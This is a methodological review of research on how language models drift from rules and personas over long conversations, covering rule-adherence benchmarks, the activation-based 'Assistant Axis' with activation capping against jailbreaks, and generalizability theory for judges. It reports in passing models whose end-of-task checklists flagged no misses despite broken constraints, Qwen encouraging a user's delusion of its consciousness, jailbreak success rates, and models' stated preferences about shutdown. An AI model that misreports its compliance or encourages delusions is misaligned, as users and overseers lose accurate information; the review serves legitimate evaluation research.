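In SEQUOR, the problem affects the Add regime most, because it starts with one rule and ends with three. Canaverde and colleagues don't list the starting accuracies alongside these changes, so this estimate assumes that every model starts at 95% and that accuracy on each of the three rules falls as much as it did under Single. At round 50, Gemini would then follow each rule 84.5% of the time and all three 60% of the time (0.845³), a fall of 35 points compared with the published 40. Across all eleven models, the estimated average fall is 58 points, compared with the published 65. If the models start at 90% instead, the estimated average fall is 60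 points.

The decline under Add is real, but the scoring accounts for most of its extra size. If adherence to each rule had not declined, accuracy would have fallen by only 9 points, from 95% to 86%. The order in which the rules arrive also seems to matter. Canaverde and colleagues found lower accuracy under Add than under Tuples once both regimes had three rules in force, a fair comparison because the scoring is then the same.

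The declines under Single and Replace remain after the correction, since only one rule is in force at a time. The decline under Tuples also remains, because the number of rules never changes, but joint scoring makes it larger. If accuracy started at 80%, the average fall of 37.5 points would mean models went from following each rule about 93% of the time to about 75%. We can't correct the Everything regime this way from the published averages, because the number of rules in force varies at random.

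### Puzzles that get harder

Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, reports one of the steepest published declines, but it doesn't hold up under scrutiny. The study gave four open models 816 puzzles, such as seating six to eight people around a table. Each round added one to three constraints ("Bob is not on Tuesday" in a scheduling puzzle), and the model had to return a complete arrangement that satisfied every constraint so far. Between rounds 1 and 10, accuracy fell from 72% to 6% for Qwen3-8B and from 93% to 40% for GPT-oss-120B. These figures come from the most successful of the four methods tested, in which a program checks each answer and gives the model up to two more attempts.

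If a model handled every round's new constraints as well as it handled the first round's, its chance of satisfying all ten sets would be:

Qwen3-8B: 0.72^10 ≈ 4%

GPT-oss-120B: 0.93^10 ≈ 48%

The published figures are 6% and 40%. Puzzles had between four and ten rounds, so probably only about 120 reached round 10, which gives the 40% a standard error of 4 to 5 points. The larger model may really get a little worse, but a constant success rate explains nearly all the decline. The constraints also interact, so an arrangement that satisfies 17 of them is harder to find than one that satisfies two, even for someone with the whole list on paper. A better test would compare round 10 with a new conversation in which the user states all the constraints at once.

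With this method the model receives a running list of the constraints, so its errors are more likely to be failures to solve the puzzle than cases of "forgetting" earlier commitments, as Kawada concludes they are. The paper's main finding is that 98–100% of the remaining errors were broken commitments and almost none were contradictions in that list. This is also less surprising than it sounds, because Kawada generated the puzzles so that all the constraints could be satisfied together at every round. The list could contradict itself only if the software that compiled it misread a constraint or picked up a wrong one from the model's reply.

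### Rules that a model can restate

Kruthof's study of research proposals, first released as *Models Recall What They Violate*, has some of the highest published failure rates. Each brief contained five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget limit or a minimum sample size. A proposal counted as a failure if the model could restate the constraints correctly but the judge gave the proposal less than full marks for following them. The table shows the results after six rounds of pressure from the user.

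| Model | Failed proposals, Opus 4.6 as judge | Failed proposals, GPT-5.4 as judge | Single constraints not met, Opus 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

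Joint scoring explains only part of the gap between the first and last columns of results, even though one stretched constraint is enough to fail a whole proposal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 6.2% of its constraints. Even if every brief had eight constraints and no proposal missed more than one, only 8 × 6.2%, or about 50%, of its proposals could have contained a miss, yet 75% failed. Opus must have failed many proposals in which it found nothing wrong when it checked the constraints one by one. Opus also classed 91% of the failures as constraints that the proposal had "stretched" and not clearly violated. The 75% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model broke a rule, although human raters did find more violations than the automated judge.

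The number of constraints stays the same throughout a conversation, so joint scoring can't have caused the decline under pressure. All seven models missed a larger share of constraints than in proposals written in a single round. After a correction for testing seven models, the increase was statistically significant only for Llama (from 3.9% to 15.2%) and Qwen (from 2.4% to 7.0%).

A high failure rate at the end of a conversation may also be only partly due to drift. In a smaller sample that Kruthof scored round by round, 42% of Gemini Flash-Lite's proposals already failed at round 1. The rate rose to 79% at round 2 and 87% at round 5. GPT-5.4's failure rate never went above 21%.

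The models' own reports did not reveal the failures. Kruthof asked the models to end with a checklist of the constraints. Five of them had missed a constraint 282 times in total, and none of their checklists flagged a miss. Like the ADHD personas' questionnaires, the checklists stayed the same while the behaviour changed.

### Rules in a system prompt

SEQUOR is weak evidence about system prompts because its user states a rule in an ordinary message ("In every reply, abide by this rule") and then asks the first question. Developers generally train models to give system prompts more weight than user messages, so models might follow a company's rule in a system prompt for longer than a user's rule.

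Canaverde and colleagues dropped the oldest messages once a conversation outgrew a model's context window. Under Single, this could remove the only statement of the rule, whereas an application would normally keep its system prompt. GPT-oss-120B is the model most likely to have been affected. Its conversations under Single averaged 95,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 50,000, and its window holds about 128,000. If the lengths were roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the conversations would have exceeded that limit. But its accuracy fell even further under Replace, where conversations were shorter and no rule was more than ten rounds old, so lost messages are probably not the main cause of its decline.

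Zhu and Yuan come closer to testing a developer's rule. Their appendix shows the rule in a system prompt, although in the main text the user states it. Their main test ended at turn 12, but they also ran a longer pilot with 40 scenarios on three models. Between turns 12 and 50, the success rate fell from 96% to 82.5% for GPT-5.4, from 54% to 32.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 100% to 95% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

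The scores don't show how much of these falls came from broken rules, because an answer also had to complete the user's task to pass. When Zhu and Yuan scored the two separately on ten answers per model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash followed the rule in all ten but passed only five, because it failed the user's task in the other five.

SEQUOR also scored the rules alone in a test of six models, which left out Gemini. The models followed 94.4% of the rules at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. With 72 answers at each point, the fall from turn 12 to turn 50 is three answers, and GPT-5.4 scored the same at both turns. Five of the seven failures at turn 50 involved counting something within the reply, which a model may get wrong in its first reply too. The test therefore gives little sign that models follow a system prompt rule less often over 50 turns, though the sample is small. Some of the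 paper's figures are also inconsistent. For example, one table gives GPT-5.4-mini an overall success rate of 98.4%, while its rates by type of rule in another table average 89.0%.

### One reply or the whole conversation

A rule that a model keeps in 99% of its replies sounds safe. But if the failures are independent, the chance of getting through a whole conversation without breaking it is

0.99^10 ≈ 90% after 10 rounds

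0.99^50 ≈ 61% after 50 rounds

A study that reported the share of conversations in which the rule was still unbroken would therefore show a steady decline, even if the model were as reliable in round 50 as in round 1. SEQUOR avoids this by reporting accuracy separately for each round, so a model that broke a rule in round 5 can still succeed in round 6.

But failures are often not independent, because a model may copy its own earlier mistakes. Suppose that 1% of conversations break the rule in every round and the rest never break it. The model still keeps the rule in 99% of its replies, but 99% of conversations get through all 50 rounds without a break, compared with 61% if failures were independent.

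Which figure matters depends on the rule. If a pharmacy's chatbot must never recommend a dose, one lapse in a conversation may do harm, so the pharmacy needs to know how many conversations have none. For a rule about tone, the share of replies that follow it is more useful. SEQUOR's averages give only the share of replies, so they don't show whether Gemini's 10.5-point fall under Single came from abandoning the rule for good in a few conversations or from lapsing occasionally in many.

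## Reading drift from a model's activations: the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures drift from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing, whereas most tests score the text it writes. The paper studies the default persona that training gives a chatbot, so "drift" here means moving away from the helpful assistant, not from a character in a system prompt. The models stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding and moved away from it in conversations about users' emotions and the nature of AI.

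### From activations to a score

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (64 in Qwen 3 32B, 80 in Llama 3.3 70B). Each layer updates a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, that carry information about the token and its context. The list is a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and a direction in that space can correspond to a property of the text, such as its tone.

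To find a direction for the assistant, Lu and colleagues had these two models and Gemma 2 27B play 275 characters, from editor to ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, which gave 1,200 replies. The models also answered the questions 1,200 times as themselves. An LLM judge then picked out the replies in which a model had fully taken on its character. The axis is the difference between two averages, taken at a middle layer:

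axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations as the characters

A reply's position is the projection of its average activations onto this axis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations had only two dimensions and that the averages were (6, 2) for the assistant and (2, 5) for the characters. The axis is (4, −3), or (0.8, −0.6) after scaling to length one. A reply with average activations of (5, 3) has the position

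0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2

On the same scale, the assistant's average is 3.6 and the characters' average is −1.4. If a later reply is at (3, 4), its position is 0, so it has moved towards the characters.

Once the axis exists, scoring needs no judge, and the same saved reply always gets practically the same score. But reading a model's activations requires access to its weights, so outside researchers can't use this method on most commercial models.

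The axis also measures only how close a model is to its default persona. The vampire in *Persistent Personas* came to sound more like an ordinary assistant, so its position on the axis would probably have risen as it lost its character. A developer who wants to track a concierge persona would have to build a separate axis from replies with and without the concierge prompt.

### Four kinds of conversation

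For the drift experiment, Lu and colleagues invented five users for each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophy about AI. Each user had 20 topics, which gave 100 conversations per domain. Each conversation had up to 15 turns, apparently counting a message and its reply as one turn. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the users in a separate set of conversations.

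The models mostly stayed near the assistant end in coding and writing, but all three drifted away from it in therapy and philosophy, whichever model played the user. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, and Llama drifted most in philosophy. The models under test had no system prompt, so decaying attention to one can't explain these results.

The simulated users may make drift look more common than it would be with real users. Their instructions described the purpose of the role-play as "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model. One simulated user was a media artist who treats chats with AI as collaborative world-building. The same instructions applied in all four domains, so they don't explain why therapy and philosophy differed from coding.

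The averages could also fall without any single conversation changing, because some conversations ended early. Suppose 50 conversations stay at position 3 and 50 at position 1, for an average of 2. If 30 of the first group end early, the average drops to about 1.6. Lu and colleagues reported averages for every turn that at least ten conversations had reached. Averaging only the conversations that ran to the end would remove this problem.

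### Topic or length

The drift may also depend more on the user's latest message than on the length of the conversation. Lu and colleagues found that the text of that message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the replies' positions on the axis. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional confessions and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them away.

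Lu and colleagues conclude that a reply's position depends mainly on the latest message and not on the model's previous position. The prediction doesn't fully establish this, because it pools all four domains. If the latest message is about grief, the earlier ones probably were too, so the same result would also include their influence.

One case study shows more directly that conversation length alone doesn't explain drift. A user told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, and its position started far from the assistant end of the axis. It moved further away when the user asked about the broker's background and back toward the assistant end when the user asked how to research investments. After enough of these ordinary questions, the position was back in the assistant's range, and Qwen refused a request for help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

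Some low positions on the axis may not be failures. A request for rougher, more ironic prose also moves a model away from the assistant end, although a good assistant should be able to write that way. To separate drift from the effect of topic, researchers could ask the same neutral question at several points in each conversation, using a separate copy of the conversation each time, as in the 2024 self-chat test.

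Even with a fixed question, the meaning of the axis might change over a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes/no questions. They replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. For questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), the false answers came to score as more factual than the true ones along this direction. Answers to general questions, such as those about basic science, kept roughly their original order.

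In measurement invariance terms, the loading had changed sign for some questions. Lampinen and colleagues also found that pushing a model along a fixed direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. They didn't test the Assistant Axis, but their example comes from the kind of conversation in which Lu and colleagues found the most drift. Rebuilding the axis from replies after 15 rounds would show whether it still points the same way.

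### Position and harmful replies

To test whether drift matters for safety, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 characters with ten harmless questions to put models into 2,750 starting positions. After each first reply, they asked 440 harmful questions, each in a separate copy of the conversation, and used an LLM judge to count the harmful answers.

The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more harmful answers followed, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. A harm rate from 440 questions has a standard error of at most 2.4 percentage points, which is too small to explain why this share is low. Harm also depends on the character. A demon gives more harmful answers than an angel, though both are about equally far from the assistant.

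Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers, so a position far from it is a useful warning sign, even though many replies given there are harmless. But the correlation comes from comparing characters assigned in the first message, most of which were also used to define the axis. It doesn't measure how much more likely harm becomes when a single conversation moves away from the assistant end between its third and twelfth rounds.

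### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, stops the activations from moving too far from the assistant end. It leaves them alone if their position is above a chosen floor, and otherwise adds just enough of the axis to bring them up to it:

new activations = old activations + axis × max(0, floor − position)

With a floor of 2, the position of the reply at (3, 4) in the earlier example has to rise from 0 to 2. Adding twice (0.8, −0.6) moves the reply to (4.6, 2.8), where its position is 2. The cap is therefore a lower limit, despite the method's name. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which adapts the method to stop models from cheating on tasks, calls the lower limit a floor and uses "cap" for an upper limit.

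For Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in tests with 1,100 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Anthropic, several of whose researchers worked on the study, reports a reduction of roughly 50% in its summary. Scores on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and some rose slightly.

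Many jailbreaks would still work with capping. Without it, between 65% and 89% succeeded, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would leave about 26% to 35% succeeding. The true benefit may also be somewhat smaller, because Lu and colleagues used the same jailbreaks to choose the floor and the layers.

Capping probably affects ordinary replies as well. The best floor was close to the default assistant's average position, so perhaps half of its normal replies fall below it. Four tests could easily miss the resulting changes in manner. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that pushing a model's activations to change one behaviour also shifted 22 to 33 others on average. Many of these shifts made replies more elaborate or more terse.

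The evidence that capping prevents drift in long conversations comes from a few case studies. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was conscious, and Qwen encouraged the delusion. With capping, Qwen answered the same user messages more cautiously. Because those messages were fixed, the test doesn't show how the user would have responded to the more cautious answers.

### Do two measures of drift agree?

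Two measures of the same thing should agree, especially if they use different methods. Psychologists call this convergent validity. If the axis measures how far a model has kept its assistant persona, its readings should match the judgement of someone who reads the replies.

Lu and colleagues compare the axis with a second direction, the one along which the characters' activations differ most. The two are similar, with a cosine of at least 0.71 at the middle layer (unrelated directions in such a large space would have a cosine close to 0). But both come from the same replies and activations, so any flaw in that data would affect both.

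Their steering experiments, which push activations along the axis, are stronger evidence. Pushing a model away from the assistant made it more likely to claim a human name or a life story, and pushing it towards the assistant reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks. *Many Are My Names* (2026) built a similar axis and added a control matched for geometry, because the size and angle of a push can matter as well as its meaning.

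*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of drift in long coding sessions, reports a less favourable result for Qwen 3 32B in an appendix. Its LLM judge scores replies from 0 to 3 on how well they keep the assistant's usual reserve, for example by not claiming a favourite programming language.

After part of a real coding session, Qwen's position was further from the assistant end than in a fresh conversation. The researchers then pushed its activations back by 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times the difference. The position recovered steadily, but the judge's score fell by 0.24 points. The correlation between position and score was −0.80. If it was calculated from only the four doses, a rank correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance one time in three. So the appendix gives no sign that steering restored the assistant's manner, but it doesn't show that steering made it worse.

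The table compares the tests.

| | Lu and colleagues, steering | Lu and colleagues, capping | *ContextEcho*, steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers changed in Qwen | One middle layer | Layers 46 to 53 | Layer 32 |
| Size of the push | Relative to the average size of the activations | Enough to reach the floor | 0 to 1.5 times the measured difference |
| What the model had read | Role prompts or jailbreaks | Mainly jailbreaks | Part of a coding session |
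| What the judge scored | Claimed identity or harm | Harm | Reserve about preferences and experiences |

The last row may explain most of the disagreement. A model can say that it likes Python and still refuse to help with a cyberattack, so the axis could predict harm well but be poor at predicting whether a model claims to have preferences. The steering may also have differed in strength, since the two studies scaled it differently. Lu and colleagues found that capping had to cover several layers to be useful, although their steering at a single layer did reduce harm. *ContextEcho* didn't check whether its steering made Qwen's replies less fluent, and a loss of fluency could have affected the judge's score.

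The two studies' results on coding also seem to conflict, since coding barely moved the models in Lu and colleagues' conversations. But those conversations were short chats with a simulated user, while *ContextEcho* used logs of an AI agent at work. For the steering test, *ContextEcho* measured the difference in position against a conversation with no history, so any long text might have produced some of the difference. Comparing against a control prefix would show how much.

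A direct test of convergent validity would compare each reply's activation score with human ratings of how much the reply still sounds like the assistant. It should compare how the two measures change within each conversation. Across all replies, they could correlate just because therapy conversations score lower than coding conversations on both.

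## How many conversations, questions and judges are enough: generalizability theory

Every drift score comes from particular conversations, probes and judges, and different ones might have given a different score. An ordinary reliability coefficient lumps these influences together as error. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates each influence separately and then predicts how reliable the test would be with, for example, twice as many judges. No published study appears to have used it to plan a test of drift over long conversations, but two studies from 2026 applied it to short tests of AI models. They show how the theory works and how much data it can require.

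### Splitting the variance

In generalizability theory, the object of measurement is whatever researchers want to distinguish with the scores, such as people in a personality test or chatbots in a comparison of chatbots. Anything else that could differ from one version of the test to another, such as the question or the judge, is a facet. A facet can be random or fixed. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* explains that treating raters as random means regarding them as a sample from a large pool of interchangeable raters. If researchers care only about the raters they used, the facet is fixed.

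In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) applied this to the preferences that language models express about their own treatment. The study asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including being shut down, losing their memory between conversations and being able to leave a distressing interaction. It used five instruments, or ways of asking. One made the model choose between two outcomes, and another asked it to predict such a choice. A third asked how much of one outcome the model would trade for another. In the last two, the model collected points until the penalty attached to them became too high, with the penalty described either in numbers or in words. The study repeated the full set of questions five times with each model. All the prompts were single messages, so the study did not test long conversations.

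The analysis requires a score in every cell of the design. Some scores were missing for Claude, Llama and Hermes, partly because of refusals and cut-off answers, so Hung analysed only the other five models. Three of the resulting variance components are relevant here.

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | Differences between models' preferences that hold whichever instrument is used |
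| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | Differences between models' preferences that change with the instrument |
| Residual | 0.3279 | Differences between repeats of the same test |

Suppose one model seems to mind being shut down more than another does. This difference adds to the first component if all five instruments show it, and to the second if the forced choices show it but the points games show the opposite. The second component makes up 0.1963/(0.0279 + 0.1963), or 87.6%, of the two combined. Noise in the estimates would produce some of that share even if the instruments measured exactly the same thing. In 200 simulated studies with no instrument effect, the share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%, so most of the 87.6% probably reflects real differences between the instruments.

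Like any reliability coefficient, the generalizability coefficient is the true variance divided by the true variance plus the error variance. The difference is that the error variance is now a sum of separate terms, each divided by the number of conditions that the researcher averages over. Hung averaged over five instruments, and over 25 answers in all:

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) ≈ 0.348

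### Predicting a test that nobody has run

Once the components are known, the same formula predicts the coefficient for other designs. This is called a decision study. For a coefficient of 0.80, the usual target, the error variance has to be a quarter of the true variance, or 0.0279/4 ≈ 0.00698. One instrument with five repeats has an error variance of 0.1963 + 0.3279/5 ≈ 0.2619, so the number of instruments needed is

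0.2619 / 0.00698 ≈ 37.5

or 38 in practice. More repeats would hardly help. Going from five repeats to ten raises the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, while going from five instruments to ten raises it to 0.516. Even with unlimited repeats, five instruments could not get past 0.42.

The figure of 38 instruments is very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the coefficient, calculated from the published variances and the size of the design, runs from about 0.03 to 0.58, which corresponds to anywhere from 15 to several hundred instruments.

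The prediction also assumes that new instruments would differ from the old ones as much as the old ones differ from each other. But Hung's instruments fall into groups that give similar results. When results are averaged over all eight models, the forced choices and the predictions of those choices give almost identical rankings of the outcomes (a correlation of 0.99), and the two points games give fairly similar ones (0.86). The forced choices had a correlation of only 0.01 with one points game and −0.29 with the other. Thirty-three more variations on the forced choice would therefore add much less than the formula predicts.

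A single coefficient can also hide large differences between questions. When Hung analysed each outcome separately, the coefficient was 0.894 for whether a model would rather keep human oversight, and zero for four others, including the deletion of its weights. A persona test could easily have the same problem, reliably showing which chatbots stay courteous but not which keep their sense of humour.

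A persona can be measured with a questionnaire or by having a judge rate the replies. In the ADHD experiments, these two instruments gave different results on whether the persona had faded. A study that uses only one of them cannot estimate how much error comes from the choice of instrument.

### A coefficient from only five models

The second study shows how uncertain the coefficient can be. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety scores hold up when a model works inside a scaffold, which is software that routes a request through several calls to the model. Six models took four benchmarks, on social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusals and sycophancy. They answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers. Gringras then asked how reliable a composite score would be if it averaged over the four benchmarks and the four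 ways of running the model.

The coefficient was 0.251. The largest source of variance was the interaction between model and benchmark, at 58.8%, so a model's standing depended heavily on the benchmark used. In a decision study, the predicted coefficient rose to 0.51 with twelve benchmarks and eight ways of running the models.

However, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.251 runs from 0 to 0.879, so the composite could be worthless or very good. The interval is wide because the analysis included only five models, as the sixth lacked usable data on a benchmark. Thousands of answers help to estimate each model's scores precisely, but five models provide very little information about how much models differ in general. Gringras calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing five models at random from the five, with replacement, and such a draw contains only 3.4 different models on average.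 The estimate also changed to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could keep all six models, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions.

Gringras concludes that a single composite score should not decide whether a company releases a model, which is reasonable given that interval. But the study does not show that such scores are unreliable. Like Hung's study, it did not involve long conversations.

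Drift studies usually test between three and eleven models, so their coefficients would be about as uncertain. The error variance is easier to estimate, because every answer contributes to it. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of benchmarks that LLM judges score, therefore recommends reporting the smallest difference between two models that a test can detect:

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

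This is the smallest reliable change from the discussion of test-retest reliability, used to compare two models instead of two times. It does not include the true variance. With 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompts), Anand could estimate this quantity to within about 7%, while the uncertainty in the variance between systems was more than 100%.

### Why a turn share of 1.3% does not mean 1.3% drift

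*Stable Personas* comes closest to applying this kind of analysis to drift. For its 18-turn conversations, it reports how much of the variance in the judges' ratings came from each source.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Persona (high, moderate, low or none) | 80.3% |
| Residual | 6.9% |
| Conversation | 5.7% |
| Model | 4.0% |
| Prompt format | 1.8% |
| Turn (6, 12 or 18) | 1.3% |

The judges' ratings of the high personas fell by 3.5 points, a fifth of their starting value. The paper nevertheless cites the small share of variance for turn in the same judges' ratings as a sign of "high temporal stability".

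Part of the explanation is that these are shares of a total, and the total depends on which personas the researchers chose. Personas with almost no symptoms and personas with severe ones are bound to get very different scores, and that difference makes up most of the total. The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough recalculation with only the high and moderate personas, leaving out the low personas and the models with no persona. The persona share then drops from 80% to about 17%, and the turn share rises from 1.3% to about 11%, although the drift itself hasn't changed. The same method gives 81% and 1.3% for all four conditions, so it seems accurate enough.

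As in the earlier ICC examples, reliability coefficients depend on which objects are compared. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) gives an extreme case from tests of which brands language models recommend, a service that the author's company sells. With five runs of each question, the coefficient for the number of brands in an answer was 0.96 across 250 different questions, but 0.27 across five versions of one question about gifts.

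The statistical model behind the table also has no term for an interaction between persona and turn, so it treats any such interaction as residual noise. The turn term applies the same shift to every persona, but the high and moderate personas' scores fell while the others rose slightly. The term captures only the average of these changes, a fall of about 1.7 points when each condition is weighted by its number of conversations. If the high personas' scores had fallen by three points and those of an equal number of low personas had risen by three, the turn share would have been zero, even though every persona had moved towards the middle. In the actual data, the interaction is about as large as the turn term, by another rough calculation from the averages.

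Finally, the turn term does not depend on the order of the turns. Average scores of 17.5, 15.3 and 14.0 have the same variance whether they occur in that order or as 15.3, 17.5 and 14.0, but only the first sequence is a steady decline.

### Making the change the score

All three problems go away if the score is the change from early to late, calculated as late minus early, and the test measures that change reliably. A test that reliably measures differences between people may still measure changes within them badly. *Ultra-brief Assessment of Working Memory Capacity*, a study of memory tests on smartphones, needed only two short sessions to measure differences between people reliably, but the reliability of changes from one session to the next was just 0.17. The reverse can also be true, as *When people start getting real* found when it tested a survey of how well crews live together in isolation.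 In one simulated space mission, the survey's coefficient was 0.63 for differences between crew members measured on different days and 0.95 for changes within them.

In a hypothetical drift study with invented numbers, a developer wants to know which of several chatbots drifts most between round 1 and round 60. Every chatbot gets the same scripted user messages. At both rounds, the developer puts the same probes to separate copies of each conversation, and every judge scores every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it fits the persona. Subtracting the early score from the late one gives a change for each combination of chatbot, conversation, probe and judge. These changes vary for five reasons.

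| Source | Variance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.04 | One chatbot loses more of its persona than another, whatever the test |
| Chatbot by conversation | 0.06 | It drifts most when the user complains, while another drifts most in small talk |
| Chatbot by probe | 0.05 | It loses its humour but keeps its courtesy |
| Chatbot by judge | 0.03 | One judge is more forgiving of the way this chatbot drifts |
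| Residual | 0.12 | Random variation in answers and ratings, and more complicated interactions |

The coefficient for a study with C conversations, P probes and J judges is

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06/C + 0.05/P + 0.03/J + 0.12/(C × P × J))

With one of each, this is 0.04/0.30, or 0.13. The next table compares larger designs. The scores count both rounds.

| Conversations | Probes | Judges | Scores per chatbot | Coefficient | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
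|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.13 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 200 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 20,000 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 600 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10 | 3 | 1,200 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 1,200 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 4,000 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 20 | 7 | 5,600 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

The study with 100 conversations, 100 probes and one judge has a lower coefficient than the study with ten conversations, ten probes and three judges, although it needs 33 times as many scores. Extra conversations and probes do not reduce the variance of 0.03 that comes from the judge. With one judge, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.04/(0.04 + 0.03), or 0.57. With three judges the limit is 0.80, which no real study would quite reach.

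The variances determine which facet is worth spending money on, and in another study the conversations might matter most. Judges are usually the cheapest to add because a new judge can score existing answers, while a new conversation requires another sixty replies from every chatbot.

Giving every chatbot the same scripted messages also matters. If a simulated user improvised a different conversation with each chatbot, one might seem to drift more because its conversations were harder, and the analysis could not separate differences between chatbots from differences in conversation difficulty.

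### One judge is rarely enough

A single judge also limits reliability in real data. Anand had up to nine LLM judges score the answers of 42 systems to questions from several well-known benchmarks, one answer at a time. For MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, the best possible coefficient with one judge was 0.798 if the judge came from a group of six current models, and 0.600 if the group also included a weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate. Reaching 0.80 with 30 questions would take five judges in the first case and 25 in the second. So a study that reports its reliability also has to specify the group its judges came from.

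Human raters have the same problem. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) used three annotators to test how well models choose emojis for a sentence, and removing any one of them could change which model came first. The study would have needed 27 annotators to reach a reliability of 0.80. With only three, it could not have reached that level however many sentences it added.

Luz de Araujo et al. and Canaverde et al. each relied on one judge for their main results, apart from checks on a sample of answers. With only one judge, the judge's quirks are mixed in with the differences between models, and no later calculation can separate them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about reliability statistics in general. If one judge scores everything under one wording of the instructions, the data contain no variation between scorers to analyse. The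 paper proposes varying the wording of the judge's instructions, which works even for a judge that always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

Changing the judge's task may help more than adding judges. When Anand's judges picked the better of two answers, they agreed so well that the limit for a single judge rose to 0.986, though this part of the study covered only 11 systems. Researchers studying drift could do the same by showing a judge an early and a late answer to the same probe and asking which fits the persona better. They would have to show each pair in both orders, because the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Anand compared different systems, so the gain might be smaller for two answers from one chatbot.

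A developer can estimate the variances for a decision study from a pilot that combines every conversation, probe and judge in a small sample. The pilot needs to run each combination more than once to separate random noise from the three-way interaction between conversation, probe and judge. It also helps to check that each repeat produces a new response. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8% of the repeated requests to judges returned a stored copy of the earlier response, so the judges appeared perfectly consistent.

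### Judges that agree on the ranking but not on the drift

So far, error has meant anything that could change the ranking of the chatbots. A judge who marks all of them down by the same amount doesn't affect the ranking, so the generalizability coefficient ignores it. The dependability coefficient counts such shifts as error too:

dependability coefficient = true variance / (true variance + ranking error + shared shifts)

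*Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory*, a study of how supervisors grade trainee teachers, explains that the first coefficient suits relative decisions and the second suits comparisons with a fixed standard. The consistency and absolute-agreement forms of the ICC differ in the same way. Deciding which chatbot drifts most is a relative decision, while deciding whether a chatbot drifts at all means comparing its change with a fixed standard of zero.

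LLM judges can rank people well but badly misjudge how many meet a cutoff. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (2026), Baihan Lin had 11 open models rate 189 interviews for symptoms of depression, using many combinations of wording and scoring method. Given one person who met the screening threshold on a standard questionnaire and one who did not, typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B each scored the right person higher about 80% of the time. But out of every 100 people, one model would have flagged 24 as possibly depressed and the other 80, while the questionnaire flagged 30. Lin compares such a rater to a bathroom scale whose zero is in the wrong place. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in scores, while stable differences between the people explained 10.5%.

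The dependability coefficient was 0.11 for a score from one model with one wording and one answer format. Averaging over 11 models, five wordings and three formats raised it only to 0.53. Even when every rater had to select the same number of people, two reasonably accurate raters disagreed about 18% of them, so the misplaced zero was not the only problem.

Essay marking shows a similar pattern. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, cites a study of 4,315 essays in which language models were adequate for ranking but less reliable at judging essays against an absolute standard.

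In a drift study, a judge who is half a point too harsh at both rounds does no damage, because the half point cancels out in the change. The trouble comes from a judge whose severity itself changes as the conversation gets longer. Suppose two judges score the same three chatbots and report these changes. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Chatbot | Change according to judge A | Change according to judge B |
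|---|---|---|
| First | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Second | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Third | −0.2 | +0.2 |

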